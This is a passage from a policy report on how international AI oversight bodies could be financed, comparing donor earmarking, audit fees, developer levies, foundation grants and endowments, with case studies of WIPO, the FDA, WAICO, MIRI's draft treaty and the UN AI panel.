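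Other research has found better results with core funding than with earmarked funding. Ihl and colleagues, who reviewed 36 publications, describe a study in which World Bank projects with core funding raised local economic activity by 3 per cent, compared with 1.6 per cent for projects with earmarked funding. At the UN Development Programme, projects with a larger share of core money had better outcomes but raised less money in total. Ihl and colleagues found no evidence on how earmarking affects the results or costs of the multilateral system as a whole.

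None of these studies tests whether a donor's money leads staff to soften a finding. Most of them concern help that the receiving government wants, whereas a laboratory may dread an inspection. An AI body could reasonably expect earmarking to bring extra paperwork and management problems, but it has to rely on individual cases, such as the Saudi threat, to judge the risk that donors will influence its reports.

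### Rules for accepting money

Daugirdas argues that international organisations need formal rules for voluntary contributions from states. For example, staff at WHO try to avoid relying on one donor for work on standards, but WHO does not publish the conditions attached to contributions, so outsiders cannot check whether they succeed. Staff who refuse a condition risk losing the money, and temporary staff may care less about dangers that will appear years later.

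Possible rules for earmarked contributions include a minimum number of donors for each project, a limit on any one donor's share and a list of prohibited conditions. Daugirdas offers these as options but considers detailed rules premature until organisations disclose more about their current practice. Curl recommends them for an AI organisation, but would list acceptable conditions instead of prohibited ones. This is safer for an inspectorate because donors would have to get any new condition approved first.

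Suppose the example body requires at least three donors per project and limits each to 40 per cent of the funding. One government offers $50 million to cover a set of cyberattack tests. Under the limit it may give only $20 million, so at least two other governments must provide the remaining $30 million. If they offer only $15 million, the first government may give no more than $10 million, and the project shrinks to $25 million. The limit would reduce the first government's influence, but the body could run only half the tests.

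Three close allies could also satisfy both rules and then leave together. The body might therefore count states as one donor if they coordinate their funding, though deciding which states do so would cause arguments.

The body could let donors specify a broad field of work, a region for training and a date for a financial report. It should not let them choose which company it inspects, choose the nationality of its staff or see results before other members do. It should publish every agreement, and someone other than the fundraisers should approve each one. Donors might still make private demands or take their money to a less demanding organisation, and Daugirdas warns that such competition for donors could weaken every organisation's rules.

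Curl also proposes that an AI organisation should be able to perform its core functions even if it lost all its voluntary contributions. The climate secretariat would fail this test. According to UNFCCC, the core budget its executive secretary proposed for 2026–2027 would have covered only 84 per cent of essential and recurring work. Members then adopted a smaller budget. The UN's auditors had already warned that growing dependence on supplementary money was causing operational difficulties for the secretariat.

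The example body would pass if its $200 million regular budget paid for inspections, model tests, publication of results, and the computing and legal staff needed for that work. The $50 million for cyberattack tests should be voluntary only if it pays for extra research. If inspectors need those tests to decide whether a model is dangerous, members should put them in the regular budget, even if that means dropping something else. The treaty should list the core functions, because otherwise members that wanted to save money could make the body pass by calling fewer functions essential.

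Ban's experience shows a weakness in the test. If the body used $50 million in gifts to train officials in poor countries, its inspections could continue without the gifts, but its head might still soften a report to save the training. Members could limit this danger by having a separate organisation, with its own head, run the training.

### Starting quickly and acting when others block

Strict rules on voluntary and earmarked contributions could prevent useful work, especially in a new body. A treaty may take years to enter into force, and the first assessed contributions arrive only after that. In the meantime, twenty willing governments could give $5 million each and start a $100 million inspectorate. Heinzel and colleagues find that earmarked money for development organisations has mostly added to core funding rather than replacing it, so refusing it might leave a body with less money.

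Voluntary contributions also let willing states act when others block a budget. The UN's Syria mechanism relied on them until members moved it to the regular budget. Daugirdas points out that organisations can raise this money quickly in a crisis and that it makes them less vulnerable when a member withholds its assessed contribution. If a state withheld $44 million from the example body after a harsh report, unearmarked contributions from other governments could keep the inspectors working.

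This dependence is hard to end later. Once governments are used to choosing their own projects, they have little reason to give up that control, and WHO was still far below its 50 per cent target more than a decade after Chan's complaint. A founding treaty could therefore limit voluntary funding for inspections to the first three years. After that, members would have to decide by majority vote whether to move the inspections into the regular budget or end them. This would give opponents another chance to stop the inspections, but they would have to win the vote. If they did, willing governments could continue some tests through their national AI safety institutes, but the institutes would not have any right the treaty had given inspectors to enter laboratories in other countries.

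## Fees, levies, foundations and company money

An AI inspectorate could also take money that no national parliament votes on each year. It could charge fees, receive a levy on AI developers, draw on an endowment, or accept grants from foundations and payments from a pool that companies set up themselves. Governments would find it harder to punish the inspectorate by paying late, but each source gives someone else a way to pressure it.

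| Source | Why the payer pays | Who could use it as a lever |
|---|---|---|
| Fee for a service | The payer wants the service, or the law requires it | Customers who can go elsewhere, and the member states that set the fee |
| Compulsory levy | The law requires it | The parliament that passed the law and the authority that collects the money |
| Endowment | The donor has already paid | Whoever appoints the trustees, and the state where they keep the investments |
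| Foundation grant | The foundation supports the work | The foundation, especially when the grant comes up for renewal |
| Voluntary company pool | The company expects a benefit, such as public trust | Any large company that can leave |

### What audit fees could raise

Curl suggests that an AI organisation enforcing standards could charge for audits. The US Chamber of Commerce estimates that an AI audit can cost a company hundreds of thousands of dollars, and Curl assumes a fee of about $200,000. If all 45 companies able to build their own foundation models paid this fee once a year, it would raise $9 million, or 4.5 per cent of the example body's $200 million budget. To cover the whole budget, each company would have to pay about $4.4 million. That is twice what an American listed company spends on average to comply with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a law on financial reporting.

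A flat fee also ties income to the number of companies rather than the amount of work. If mergers reduced the 45 developers to 30, the fees would fall to $6 million, although the remaining laboratories might need just as much inspection. A body that charged only when it approved a model would lose $200,000 each time it refused one, so companies should pay before the test, whatever the result.

Curl assumes that member states would pass laws requiring the audits. Without such laws, a company that expected a harsh audit could buy a milder one from a private firm. The standards organisation ISO earned nearly a third of its 2023 revenue from royalties on the sale of its standards, but its customers want those standards, while few laboratories want an inspection.

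### Who controls WIPO's budget

Members contribute little to the budget of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency. *The Governance of the World Intellectual Property Organization* (2014) describes its financial model as unique in the UN because private users pay for almost everything. Under the Patent Cooperation Treaty, an inventor pays WIPO a fee to seek protection in many countries through one application. Companies pay smaller sums to register trademarks under the Madrid system and designs under the Hague system.

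According to WIPO's *Program of Work and Budget for 2026/27*, these fees should bring in 96 per cent of its two-year income of 945 million Swiss francs, with the patent treaty providing 76 per cent. Member states contribute 35.2 million francs, less than 4 per cent. In 2017 WIPO's executive proposed cutting these contributions by a tenth, the news service Intellectual Property Watch (2017) reported.

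No government could do WIPO much damage by withholding its contribution. But the members still approve the budget, and the United States has repeatedly used its influence over that decision. In 2007 it blocked the next two-year budget because it wanted the Director General, Kamil Idris, to resign. According to a leaked American cable in Scoop's *Us Blocks Wipo Budget Over Accountability*, the budget needed a two-thirds majority, so the United States and like-minded countries had enough votes to block it but too few to pass anything themselves.

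Members adopted the budget only in the spring of 2008, together with a 5 per cent cut in the patent filing fee. Applicants kept paying fees in the meantime, and WIPO's rules let it continue spending at the previous level, so the delay did much less harm than it would have done to a body that depended on members' contributions.

In 2015 the United States objected to how WIPO spent its fees. A fraction of the members had adopted a new version of the Lisbon Agreement, which protects product names tied to a place, such as many wine and cheese names. The Lisbon system's fees did not cover its costs. The American conditions for approving the budget included separate accounts for the Lisbon system and a ban on subsidising it from other fees or members' contributions, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Differences Over GIs Threaten 2016/2017 WIPO Budget Approval*.

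Members adopted the budget that October. The United States then said the agreed text reflected that the patent and trademark systems would not support Lisbon financially (Intellectual Property Watch, 2015). A critic quoted in the same article pointed out that the designs system also regularly lost money, but the United States did not complain about it. The American objection to Lisbon was therefore probably as much about the agreement itself as about its cost. The dispute returned in 2017, when the budget committee again failed to settle how to divide the budget among WIPO's systems (Intellectual Property Watch, 2017).

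The sums were small, and even now WIPO expects only 250,000 francs in Lisbon fees over two years. A state with a grievance against an AI inspectorate could make the same kind of demand, for example that audit fees from its companies pay only for routine audits, not accident investigations.

Governments can also try to hold down the fees that their own companies and inventors pay. In 2015 WIPO's Director General wrote that, after seven years without an increase, fees would eventually have to rise. The United States, whose companies and inventors provide much of the income, replied that growing demand might be expected to lower fees, according to Intellectual Property Watch (2015). Some critics of WIPO worry that industry groups think their fees entitle them to decide what else the organisation does.

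Still, the United States doesn't always get its way. Izquierdo recounts that it wanted every reference to the UN's development goals removed from WIPO's 2026–2027 budget, but most members insisted on keeping them. Fees have given WIPO a reliable income and spared it the UN's cash crises, but its budget still needs a two-thirds majority vote.

Fees have also made WIPO dependent on demand for one service, international patent applications under the Patent Cooperation Treaty (PCT). *WIPO Looks To Diversify Its Revenue Sources From High Dependence On PCT* (New, 2018) reported on its search for other income, but the PCT's share of income has hardly changed since. For 2026–2027, WIPO expects 5 per cent fewer patent applications than it had forecast for the previous two years.

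### A levy on AI developers

Companies owe a levy whether or not they want or receive a service. The rate could be very low. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports planned capital spending for 2026 of $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. A levy of 0.027 per cent on the combined $740 billion would raise about $200 million. Amazon would pay $59 million, Alphabet $55 million, Microsoft $46 million and Meta $39 million.

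But capital spending is a poor base. The total includes buildings and equipment that have nothing to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, and it misses developers that rent their computing. It also depends on accounting choices. Microsoft has lengthened the estimated life of its data centre buildings, which will move many future leases out of its capital spending, according to Hindustan Times' *The new maths* (2026). Microsoft would then owe less even if it built as much as before.

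Revenue from the levy could also fall suddenly. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each spent more on investment than their operations generated in cash. If investors forced the four companies to halve their spending, the levy would bring in only $100 million, while the models already in use would still need testing. The members could avoid this shortfall by fixing the total to be raised and dividing it among developers, so that the rate would rise when spending fell.

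The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must pay proportionate shares of the operating costs of a new state office that will oversee them. The funding clause sets neither a total nor a formula. A company may not develop, deploy or operate such a model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

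A company that disliked the office's work therefore could not stop paying without breaking the law or leaving New York. It could still lobby the legislature to change the law, or challenge its bill in court. Either would take longer than cancelling a donation, and the legislature or the court would make the decision, not the company.

A levy on companies can make an international inspectorate more dependent on one government. The inspectorate has no power to tax, so its members would have to enact the levy. If each government collected the money from companies based in its territory and passed it on, the United States would collect the whole $200 million from these four companies. It could then withhold the inspectorate's entire income, compared with 22 per cent under the UN scale.

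Companies could pay the inspectorate directly instead. The international funds that compensate victims of oil tanker spills work this way. Companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year pay the main fund, and member governments report the quantities. An AI treaty could copy this arrangement, but a government could still repeal the law that made its companies pay, or not enforce it.

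States could also base the levy on where companies sell their products, which would let them act without the United States. If the participating countries accounted for 30 per cent of the four companies' sales, they could charge 0.09 per cent on 30 per cent of the companies' capital spending, or $222 billion, and still raise $200 million. The companies might withdraw products from small markets, and their home government might retaliate. In June 2025 Canada dropped a tax on large technology companies within days of President Trump breaking off trade talks over it. A large group of countries would be harder to intimidate, though its members would have to trust one another not to make separate deals.

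### Evidence from medicine fees

Since 1992, American law has required drug companies to pay fees when they apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for approval of a new medicine. An individual company cannot withhold the fee to punish the FDA for rejecting a drug. But the fee programme expires every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates performance goals with the industry, including deadlines for reviewing applications. The companies therefore have more influence as a group than any of them has alone.

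*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) examined whether those deadlines affected safety by comparing drugs that the FDA approved just before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. Approvals bunched before the deadlines, and the drugs in these bunches later had more safety problems, including market withdrawals and severe warnings. There were also signs that deadlines had cut short the final stage of deliberation.

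*Industry funding of the FDA* (Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, 2005) is more reassuring. It compared approvals before and after the fees began and found faster reviews and no statistically significant change in the proportion of drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons. Both results can be true, because few drugs are withdrawn and a comparison of whole periods could easily miss harm among the minority that the agency approved in a hurry.

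Neither study isolates the effect of who pays, because the fees and deadlines began at the same time. A taxpayer-funded agency with the same deadlines might have made the same mistakes. The studies do suggest that AI companies might ask for deadlines in return for paying a levy. Under a 30-day limit on every test, inspectors might approve a faulty model on the last day because they had run out of time to find the fault. A permanent levy would give companies fewer chances to bargain over such limits than one that a legislature had to renew every five years.

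### A voluntary pool of company money

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that leading developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the people who test their models. A developer could then not dismiss an assessor for a harsh report. Many assessors are small organisations, so losing one large client could ruin them. The paper gives the example of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which overlooked signs of fraud at Enron while auditing the company and earning millions from it in consulting fees.

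They suggest that each company might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. On the figures they used in 2025, that meant roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. If all the capital spending that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan for 2026 counted as spending on general-purpose AI, the four would pay a total of $370 million, more than the example body's whole budget.

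An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports part of this design. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied 473 industrial plants that had to submit environmental audits. Normally, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants then polluted less.

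The reforms were introduced together, so we cannot tell from the experiment how much central payment achieved alone. Audits were also mandatory for the plants, whereas an AI company could leave a voluntary pool and refuse the assessors access to its models. If Amazon left a $370 million pool, the pool would lose $110 million. Pooling the money also does not reduce the companies' shared interest in mild tests.

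Koivula and Tlaie would have an independent non-profit organisation run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. They would also rotate assessors between companies, give them a protected way to report interference and penalise companies that retaliate. These rules are sensible, but without a law it is hard to see who could enforce a penalty against a company free to leave. They would also like the Frontier Model Forum, an association of the leading developers, to provide the first money, which would give the industry an early say in who runs the fund.

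Companies could make their promises more credible by paying in advance. If Amazon deposited five years of contributions ($550 million) with an outside trustee, it could not reclaim the money after an unfavorable report in the second year. A company willing to bind itself that firmly has little reason to oppose a compulsory levy, which would also make its competitors pay.

### Two proposals for foundation money

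Foundations can act faster than governments and without the companies' consent. *Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution* (Harris and Deb, 2024) asks one or more philanthropists for tens of millions of dollars to run a temporary institution for three years. Its 50 to 60 experts would help governments write compatible AI laws, develop standards and test ideas such as a global licensing system. The UN could then take over the institution. At the example body's cost of $250,000 per post, the staff would cost $37.5 million to $45 million over the three years, so tens of millions is a plausible estimate.

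Harris and Deb cite two precedents. In 1997, when the United States was withholding more than $1 billion from the UN, the media owner Ted Turner announced a gift of $1 billion for UN causes. The UN set up an office and a joint committee to keep control over how it used the money. The Gates Foundation gave the World Health Organization $531 million in 2018–2019, more than any government except that of the United States. The danger is that a private foundation that gives so much can steer health policy without answering to voters or to the organisation's members.

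Deb worked for the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, so the proposal comes partly from the kind of donor that would gain influence under it. Harris and Deb acknowledge that philanthropic wealth is never apolitical and call for checks on the funders. They agree that the institution would eventually need a democratic mandate. But if the UN accepted the institution after three years without an agreed source of income, its staff would have to compete for the same scarce contributions as every other UN office.

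The need for it has also changed. When Harris and Deb wrote in September 2024, they saw no intergovernmental body with a role in governing AI. The UN's scientific panel now does some of the expert work. Nobody yet carries out inspections, and a foundation could not fill that gap with money alone, because only governments can give inspectors a legal right to enter a laboratory.

A more recent proposal avoids this difficulty by relying mainly on public information. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) propose an international team to watch for AI systems operating outside human control. It would look for evidence in incident databases, internet records and published chatbot conversations. They estimate that the team would need about $50 million over its first two or three years, which would come mainly from foundations independent of the AI companies. They consider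 direct government funding problematic because a government's national interests could interfere with monitoring AI systems in its own country.

Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that this plan has weaknesses. Foundations are not democratically accountable, and they can lose interest faster than governments change. Foundations that fund AI safety also have their own assumptions about which risks matter and how soon they will arrive, and these could shape what the team looks for. Bollinger and colleagues would treat company money that comes through an intermediary as cautiously as a direct payment. They would accept computing power and model access from companies only under agreements that give the companies no say over what the team studies or publishes.

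Most foundations that fund AI safety are in the United States, with a smaller group in the United Kingdom. A team that depended on them might focus on the risks, companies and countries they knew best, and governments elsewhere could reasonably doubt that it was international. Foundations in the Gulf, China or continental Europe might have close ties to governments with their own AI ambitions, so turning to them instead would not solve the problem.

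Bollinger and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the share that any one funder or region may provide, and having several governments contribute through existing international arrangements. Like the caps on government donors, such limits can shrink a budget. If American foundations offered $14 million of a $20 million yearly budget, and no country's foundations could supply more than half, the budget would fall to $12 million. Governments could fill the gap, but they could also withdraw their contributions.

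### Endowments

An endowment would protect an inspectorate from donors who change their minds, provided the donors gave up any right to reclaim the money. At a real return of 3 per cent, covering only the example body's inspections, at $80 million a year, would take an endowment of about $2.7 billion. A gift the size of Turner's would produce $30 million a year. A one-off levy of 0.36 per cent on one year's capital spending by the four companies would pay for the whole inspection endowment, but every government involved would have to enact it.

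Control would then pass to the trustees who invest the money and decide how much to release. If the member states appointed them all, a hostile majority could replace them and cut the yearly payment. The treaty could instead give trustees long, staggered terms and fix the payment by formula. A host state might still freeze any investments held there, so the trustees should spread the money across several countries.

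The endowment's trustees should avoid shares in AI developers and their main suppliers, even if that lowers the return. If the endowment held many technology shares, a report that frightened investors away from AI would reduce the inspectors' own income. These shares can fall quickly, as on 30 October 2026, when companies in the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology shares, lost more than $1 trillion in market value.

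## How founded and proposed AI bodies would be financed

Governments founded the existing international AI bodies to study, discuss or spread the technology, and none of these bodies has a budget for inspections. The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai will get its money from members' contributions, gifts and earnings from projects. The UN's scientific panel on AI, and the yearly Global Dialogue at which governments discuss its report, rely mainly on existing UN staff. The UN Secretary-General has outlined a voluntary fund to help poorer countries use AI. National AI institutes cooperate through a network that has no common budget. The most detailed budget rules for an inspecting agency are in a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

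| | WAICO | MIRI's draft agency | UN panel and Dialogue | Proposed Global Fund for AI | Network of national institutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes the budget | Probably for the Council's financial regulations to settle | Executive Council of 15 states | Secretary-General, as part of the UN's budget | Applicants propose projects | Each government, for its own institute |
| Who approves it | Council of all members, by consensus or else two thirds of those voting | Conference of all parties; no stated majority | UN General Assembly | Steering committee of donors, UN bodies and others; no stated majority | Each country separately |
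| Who pays | Members, on a scale based on Postal Union classes | Members, on a scale based on the UN's | UN members, through existing resources | Governments and foundations, perhaps companies | Each government |
| Gifts | From companies and others, if the Council approves | From members, for research and capacity-building | From states, companies and foundations, with public disclosure | The whole fund consists of gifts | Each country's own rules |
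| If a large payer leaves | It owes its dues for at least a year after giving notice | It would lose the right to own many AI chips | The UN as a whole runs short of cash | The fund makes fewer grants | Its institute leaves with it |

### Contributions and gifts in Shanghai

WAICO's agreement takes effect after three ratifications. China ratified first, and the number of founding members had risen from 29 to 38 by 9 November 2026, according to Cao and Sun (2026) in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*. Later that month Russia's government became the second known to accept the agreement and told its foreign ministry to notify China, as Vesti's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* reported. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November as both the date the agreement takes effect and the date of the Russian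 decree, so it may have confused the two.

WAICO members are already proposing new spending. Iran asked for a department of AI ethics at a November meeting in Beijing, which the Tehran Times article *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* calls the organisation's first summit. A department with eight staff would need $2 million a year at the example body's cost of $250,000 each.

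Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has reviewed the agreement's articles. Under Article 9, the Council sets each member's annual contribution on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's contribution classes, and may also consider a country's level of development and capacity to pay. Magliveras finds it unclear why the founders chose the postal model.

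One possible reason is WAICO's membership. According to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, the 37 members in August 2026 came mostly from Asia, Africa and Latin America, and most have limited technological capabilities. The Business Times' *Waico* reports that the first 29 included no G7 or European Union state. China pays 20 per cent of the UN's regular budget, while the other founding members together pay about 6 per cent. If WAICO scaled up the UN's rates to cover its own budget, China would owe roughly three quarters of it.

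Suppose WAICO spends $50 million a year, the bottom of the range that Curl's funding primer gives for political coordination. China takes the top class of 50 units, and the other 37 members average three units each. That makes 161 units at about $311,000 each. China would pay $15.5 million, or 31 per cent, instead of $37.5 million on the scaled-up UN scale. But a very poor member in the half-unit class would owe $155,000 instead of at most about $19,000. The Council could reduce such bills by using its right to consider capacity to pay, but this would move some of the burden back to China.

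Article 9 also allows contributions from governments, international organisations, companies, individuals and other entities. Magliveras presumes that "governments" here means those of non-members. The Council must approve each contribution, which may not "prejudice, restrict, distort, or alter" the organisation's purposes or functions. This test would stop a donor from changing WAICO's purposes, but it would still let donors profit from its existing work. If an AI developer offered $10 million to train officials in 20 countries on its own models, the gift would fit the organisation's purposes and make 20 governments familiar with one supplier's products. In the commentary, Magliveras mentions no limit on a single donor's share and no duty to publish the terms of a gift.

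The organisation may also keep "lawful revenue generated from cooperative projects", which Magliveras takes to mean it could sell services. One of its functions is to match members that need AI with members that can supply it. If it arranged $500 million of deals a year and charged a 2 per cent commission, it would earn $10 million a year. Its staff would then have a reason to promote the largest suppliers and play down doubts about their models.

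### How few votes can pass WAICO's budget

Article 7 requires at least two thirds of all members to attend a Council session. The members present must try to reach consensus, and if they fail "after every effort has been exhausted", two thirds of those present and voting can decide. With the original 29 members, the quorum is 20, so a decision at the smallest valid meeting needs 14 votes if everyone votes. Magliveras calculates 13, which would be enough if one of the 20 abstained.

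| Members | Quorum | Votes needed if only a quorum attends and all vote | Votes needed if every member votes | Votes against that would block a budget if every member votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 | 10 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 | 13 |

Thirteen of the 38 members can also prevent a meeting by staying away. If all thirteen were in the half-unit class, they would together pay 4 per cent of the budget in the example above. China would pay 31 per cent and have one vote. Its influence would come from hosting the headquarters, having started the organisation, and being home to the most likely corporate donors.

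The voting rule sets no deadline for seeking consensus, whereas the chemical weapons treaty specifies a 24-hour delay. A member that disliked the budget could keep insisting that the others had not yet made every effort to reach it. The Council's chairperson would probably have to rule on this, but according to Magliveras the agreement does not detail the chairperson's powers. A sympathetic chairperson could prolong the talks until the financial year began. The rules of procedure may settle the matter.

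The low number of ratifications creates a different problem at the start. Magliveras warns that if only three states have joined, a meeting of two would be valid and one vote could carry a decision. One vote would be enough only if the other member present abstained, since otherwise both must agree. But even two votes would be very few for the Council's early decisions, which include the financial regulations and the contribution scale. China and Russia could adopt both over the objection of a third member. States that ratified later would inherit those rules and need consensus or a two-thirds majority to change them.

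Those regulations will probably also settle who drafts the budget, because Magliveras's commentary mentions no clause on this in the agreement. SESEC describes the Secretariat as the organ that carries out the Council's decisions. If the regulations let the head of the Secretariat send an estimate directly to the Council, all the members would see what the staff thought the work required. The regulations might instead give the drafting to a small committee of governments.

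A member can leave by giving at least a year's written notice, but it still owes its unpaid contributions. If China left in the example above, it would owe WAICO another $15.5 million. The other members would have a year to plan and find WAICO a new home, though they would probably wind up the organisation rather than replace China.

### An inspecting agency on paper

MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would ban the development of superintelligence and create an International Superintelligence Agency to check compliance. It describes itself as an illustration written by people who are neither policymakers nor experts in international law. It is therefore unfair to assume that every gap is deliberate, but drafters of a real treaty could easily copy the gaps.

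*Article III* gives the agency a Conference of all parties, an Executive Council of 15 and a Technical Secretariat under a Director-General. The Council recommends the budget and the Conference adopts it. The draft explicitly lets the Director-General propose changes to technical definitions and inspection rules, but doesn't mention a role in proposing the budget. At the chemical weapons and nuclear agencies, which the draft's notes cite as precedents, the Director-General prepares the first budget figures.

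In practice the Secretariat would probably prepare the budget estimates here too, because it would have a division for administration and finance, and the Council's duties include approving the Secretariat's recommendations. But the Council would not have to show the Secretariat's original request beside its own recommendation, so the other parties, as at the nuclear agency, might never learn what the Council had cut.

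The Council needs ten members for a quorum and takes most decisions by simple majority, so six votes could settle the recommendation if only ten members attended, and eight if all did. Five large payers that opposed an increase would need three allies to stop it in MIRI's Council, compared with seven under the rules of the nuclear agency's Board.

Five of the Council's 15 seats belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council: the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France. On the current UN scale, these five would owe about 52 per cent of the regular budget but hold a third of the seats. They would also have no veto, which is an unusual concession to ask of them, and at least some would probably demand a veto before signing.

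The same Council approves challenge inspections, which follow a suspicion of cheating, and appoints the Director-General for a four-year term that it can renew once. It can recall the Director-General by a two-thirds majority. Eight states could therefore refuse an inspection and recommend a smaller inspection budget, and ten could remove a Director-General who objected to either.

Article III gives each party one vote in the Conference and sets the quorum at a majority of parties, but it does not specify how large a majority the budget needs. With 100 parties and simple majority voting, 26 votes at a meeting of 51 could adopt a budget. Article III also does not specify whether the Conference may amend the Council's figures or what the agency may spend if the parties adopt no budget. In the agenda-setter model, these two rules largely determine how much power the Council's recommendation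 has.

### Who would pay for the draft treaty's inspections

Assessed contributions would pay for the agency's regular budget, on a scale "derived from the UN assessment scale". The Executive Council would set the scale's floor and ceiling by a simple majority of its 15 governments. In the example body, lowering the ceiling from 22 to 10 per cent would shift $44 million a year in contributions from the United States and China to the other members. The two would need six more votes on the Council to do this, but no majority of the full membership could stop them unless another article gave it that power.

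The parties may also make voluntary contributions, which Article III lists as funding for safety research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) and interpretability (finding out how they reach their results), and for helping governments build their own capacity. The list does not include inspections. If it is complete, no government could pay for extra inspections of a rival, or fund the inspectors' favourite project and then withdraw the money. This is the draft's best protection against donor influence, though an explicit treaty ban on voluntary funding for inspections would be safer.

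The restriction would cause the most difficulty at the beginning. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each party would have to move every cluster of AI chips larger than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities, and the agency would monitor the moves on site. Four months of work would cost $67 million at the example body's rate of spending, while the first assessed contributions would only just be arriving. The states that signed the chemical weapons treaty dealt with this problem by funding a preparatory commission in the four years before the treaty took effect.

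The regular work might also cost far more than $200 million. If the parties gathered their chips in 1,000 facilities and the agency inspected each once a year at the example body's price of $400,000 per inspection, the inspections alone would cost $400 million. Remote monitoring might be cheaper, but the agency would need people to check its results.

Funding would affect safety most directly through the rule for approving training runs. Developers would report planned runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ computing operations to the agency, and a run would count as approved if the agency did not respond within 30 days. If developers filed 100 reports a month and 50 reviewers handled two each, a budget cut that removed ten reviewers would leave 20 reports a month without a review. The agency could extend the deadline any number of times by giving notice that it needed more time, but governments could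 appeal against excessive delay to the Director-General or the Executive Council. States that had recommended the budget cut could therefore hear appeals about delays it had caused.

The workload could also rise sharply between budgets. In an emergency, the Director-General may change the computing limits immediately for up to 30 days without the Council's approval. If a new training method made smaller runs dangerous and the Director-General lowered the limit, the number of reports might suddenly double, and the agency would have to review them with its existing staff.

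The draft treaty is harsher than the UN Charter on a large payer that leaves. Article I would allow only parties to own or operate AI chips that could be used to develop superintelligence without supervision. A government that left to save $44 million a year would risk losing access to hardware worth far more. That risk would probably keep most countries in the treaty, but it would be much less likely to keep the United States, whose companies design most of the leading chips. The other parties would also need considerable courage to enforce the rule against any nuclear power. A state could also stay in the treaty and not pay, because Article III contains no penalty for arrears.

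### The UN panel and its existing resources

The UN General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue in August 2025 through resolution 79/325, *Круг ведения и условия создания и функционирования Независимой международной научной группы* (2025). The panel produces one summary of existing research each year, which should inform policy without prescribing it. The Dialogue meets for a day or two each year, alternating between Geneva and New York.

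The UN General Assembly did not give its scientific panel on AI or its Global Dialogue on AI Governance a budget. It asked the Secretary-General to help provide secretariat support "within existing resources", drawing on staff across the UN system. If ten staff costing $250,000 each supported the panel, their departments would have $2.5 million less for other work. Those departments had little to spare, because the UN's job cuts had taken effect a few weeks before the panel's term began.

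Having no separate budget line makes it harder for a government to withhold its share of the panel's funding, as the United States does with activities it dislikes. The American share of the panel's $2.5 million would be $550,000, but the United States could not work this out unless someone had calculated the total. But the panel's supporters also have no figure to defend, and a department could reassign three of the ten staff without any government voting on it.

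The Assembly also encouraged states, companies, financial institutions, foundations and other donors to support the panel and the Dialogue, for example by paying for travel from developing countries. Voluntary contributions must be public, but the resolution does not cap contributions from a single donor or exclude AI companies.

Travel funding can make attendance depend on a single donor. At $5,000 per person, a company could bring 100 delegates to Geneva for $500,000. If it stopped paying, the countries with the fewest experts would have to stay at home. Several donors paying into one travel fund would reduce this risk, especially if UN staff, rather than the donors, chose the travellers.

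The General Assembly took more care over the panel's experts than over its donors. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and panel members must keep this information up to date. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN. These rules matter more than budget rules for a panel that reviews published research, since a biased expert can affect a report directly. The Assembly can reconsider the terms in its 2027–2028 session, when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, the UN agreement that led to the panel. If it asked the panel to run its own tests, the panel would need money for computing time in addition to its existing staff.

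### Gifts and bonds for poorer countries

The UN Secretary-General's *人工智能能力建设的创新自愿筹资备选方案*, presented in July 2025, sets out ways to pay for AI skills, data and computing in poorer countries. The main option is a voluntary Global Fund for AI with initial funding of $1 billion to $3 billion. Over two to four years, it would help a group of countries with almost no AI capacity acquire basic computing, data, trained staff and a national AI strategy. In 2024, 84 per cent of the least developed countries had no such strategy.

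A steering committee of donors, UN bodies, representatives of the countries receiving help, and others would guide the fund. Independent technical experts would review the investments. A separate advisory group would hear from small donors and civil society and keep commercial interests from dominating. The fund would publish its contributions and decisions and close once it met its targets.

Governments and foundations would provide the core funding. The Secretary-General also suggests that large technology platforms could give 0.01 to 0.05 per cent of the value of relevant transactions. Raising $1 billion this way would require $10 trillion in transactions at the lower rate or $2 trillion at the higher one. The Secretary-General compares the idea with a tax on airline tickets that has raised more than $2.5 billion for global health since 2006, about $130 million a year. Airlines had to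 collect that tax, but a platform could leave the AI scheme whenever its profits fell.

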